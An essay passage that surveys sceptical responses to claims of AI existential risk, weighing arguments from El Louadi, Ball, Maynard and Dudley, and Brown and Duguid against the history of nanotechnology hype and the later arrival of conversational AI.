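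Other critics dispute the case for AI danger without relying on nanotechnology. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, pointed to lagging revenues and called the idea of an existential threat a speculative hypothesis amplified by a financial bubble. His revenue argument is much weaker now that OpenAI's annualised revenue has passed $40 billion, which it did in August 2026, according to The Business Times, about twice its 2025 level. But high revenue doesn't make a product dangerous, and he was right that nobody has demonstrated a probability of extinction.

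In October 2026 Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argued that the public should reject the AI industry's framing of the question instead of arguing over percentages. He was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, and to a colleague of Coxon's who put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years above 10 per cent. Ball thinks AI companies have encouraged a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and have presented technical progress as a law of nature.

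His complaint about inevitability matters for the proliferation argument, because if people can choose not to build a technology, nobody has to build it first. This gives a reason to think governments could stop a dangerous AI, but neither it nor the companies' motives show whether the AI would be safe. A tobacco company's claim that its product relaxes people is suspicious because it helps sales, but a company that says its product may kill its customers could be boasting, telling the truth or both. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) takes a more useful approach by reviewing the unstated assumptions behind the claims of danger, since assumptions can be checked one at a time.

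Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley draw a different lesson from nanotechnology in *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI* (The Conversation, 2023). They treat the field as an example for AI developers to follow, because people in it thought early about how to develop the technology responsibly. They doubt that people working on AI have learned from this. On their reading, worrying about a danger that never came can still produce useful habits and institutions.

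The essay that calls nanotechnology the AI of the 2000s distinguishes the popular picture of a technology from the work done under its name. The picture of tiny robots failed, but chemists and physicists went on to make valuable things that had little to do with tiny robots. The essay argues that AI would be less likely to survive such a failure, because the chatbot that creates the impression of a thinking machine is also the product on sale, and because private investors have put far more money into AI than governments put into nanotechnology. Its argument implies that AI could change the world without becoming the kind of agent Yudkowsky fears. AI could also do great harm in a way neither enthusiasts nor alarmists have pictured.

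The hardest evidence for the sceptics to explain is that one of their own arguments was right about assemblers but wrong about talking machines. In 2001 Brown and Duguid warned against treating what is theoretically feasible as practically feasible, and they applied this reasoning to both assemblers and AI. They listed computers that could handle ordinary language among the promises that were always just around the corner, and wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language, learning and common sense of a five-year-old. They also cited a conference on humanoid robots in 2000, where experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale of zero to five. Today hundreds of millions of people talk to computers in ordinary language. In 2001 assemblers and talking machines both had a record of broken promises,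 so nobody could have used that record to tell which of the two was coming.
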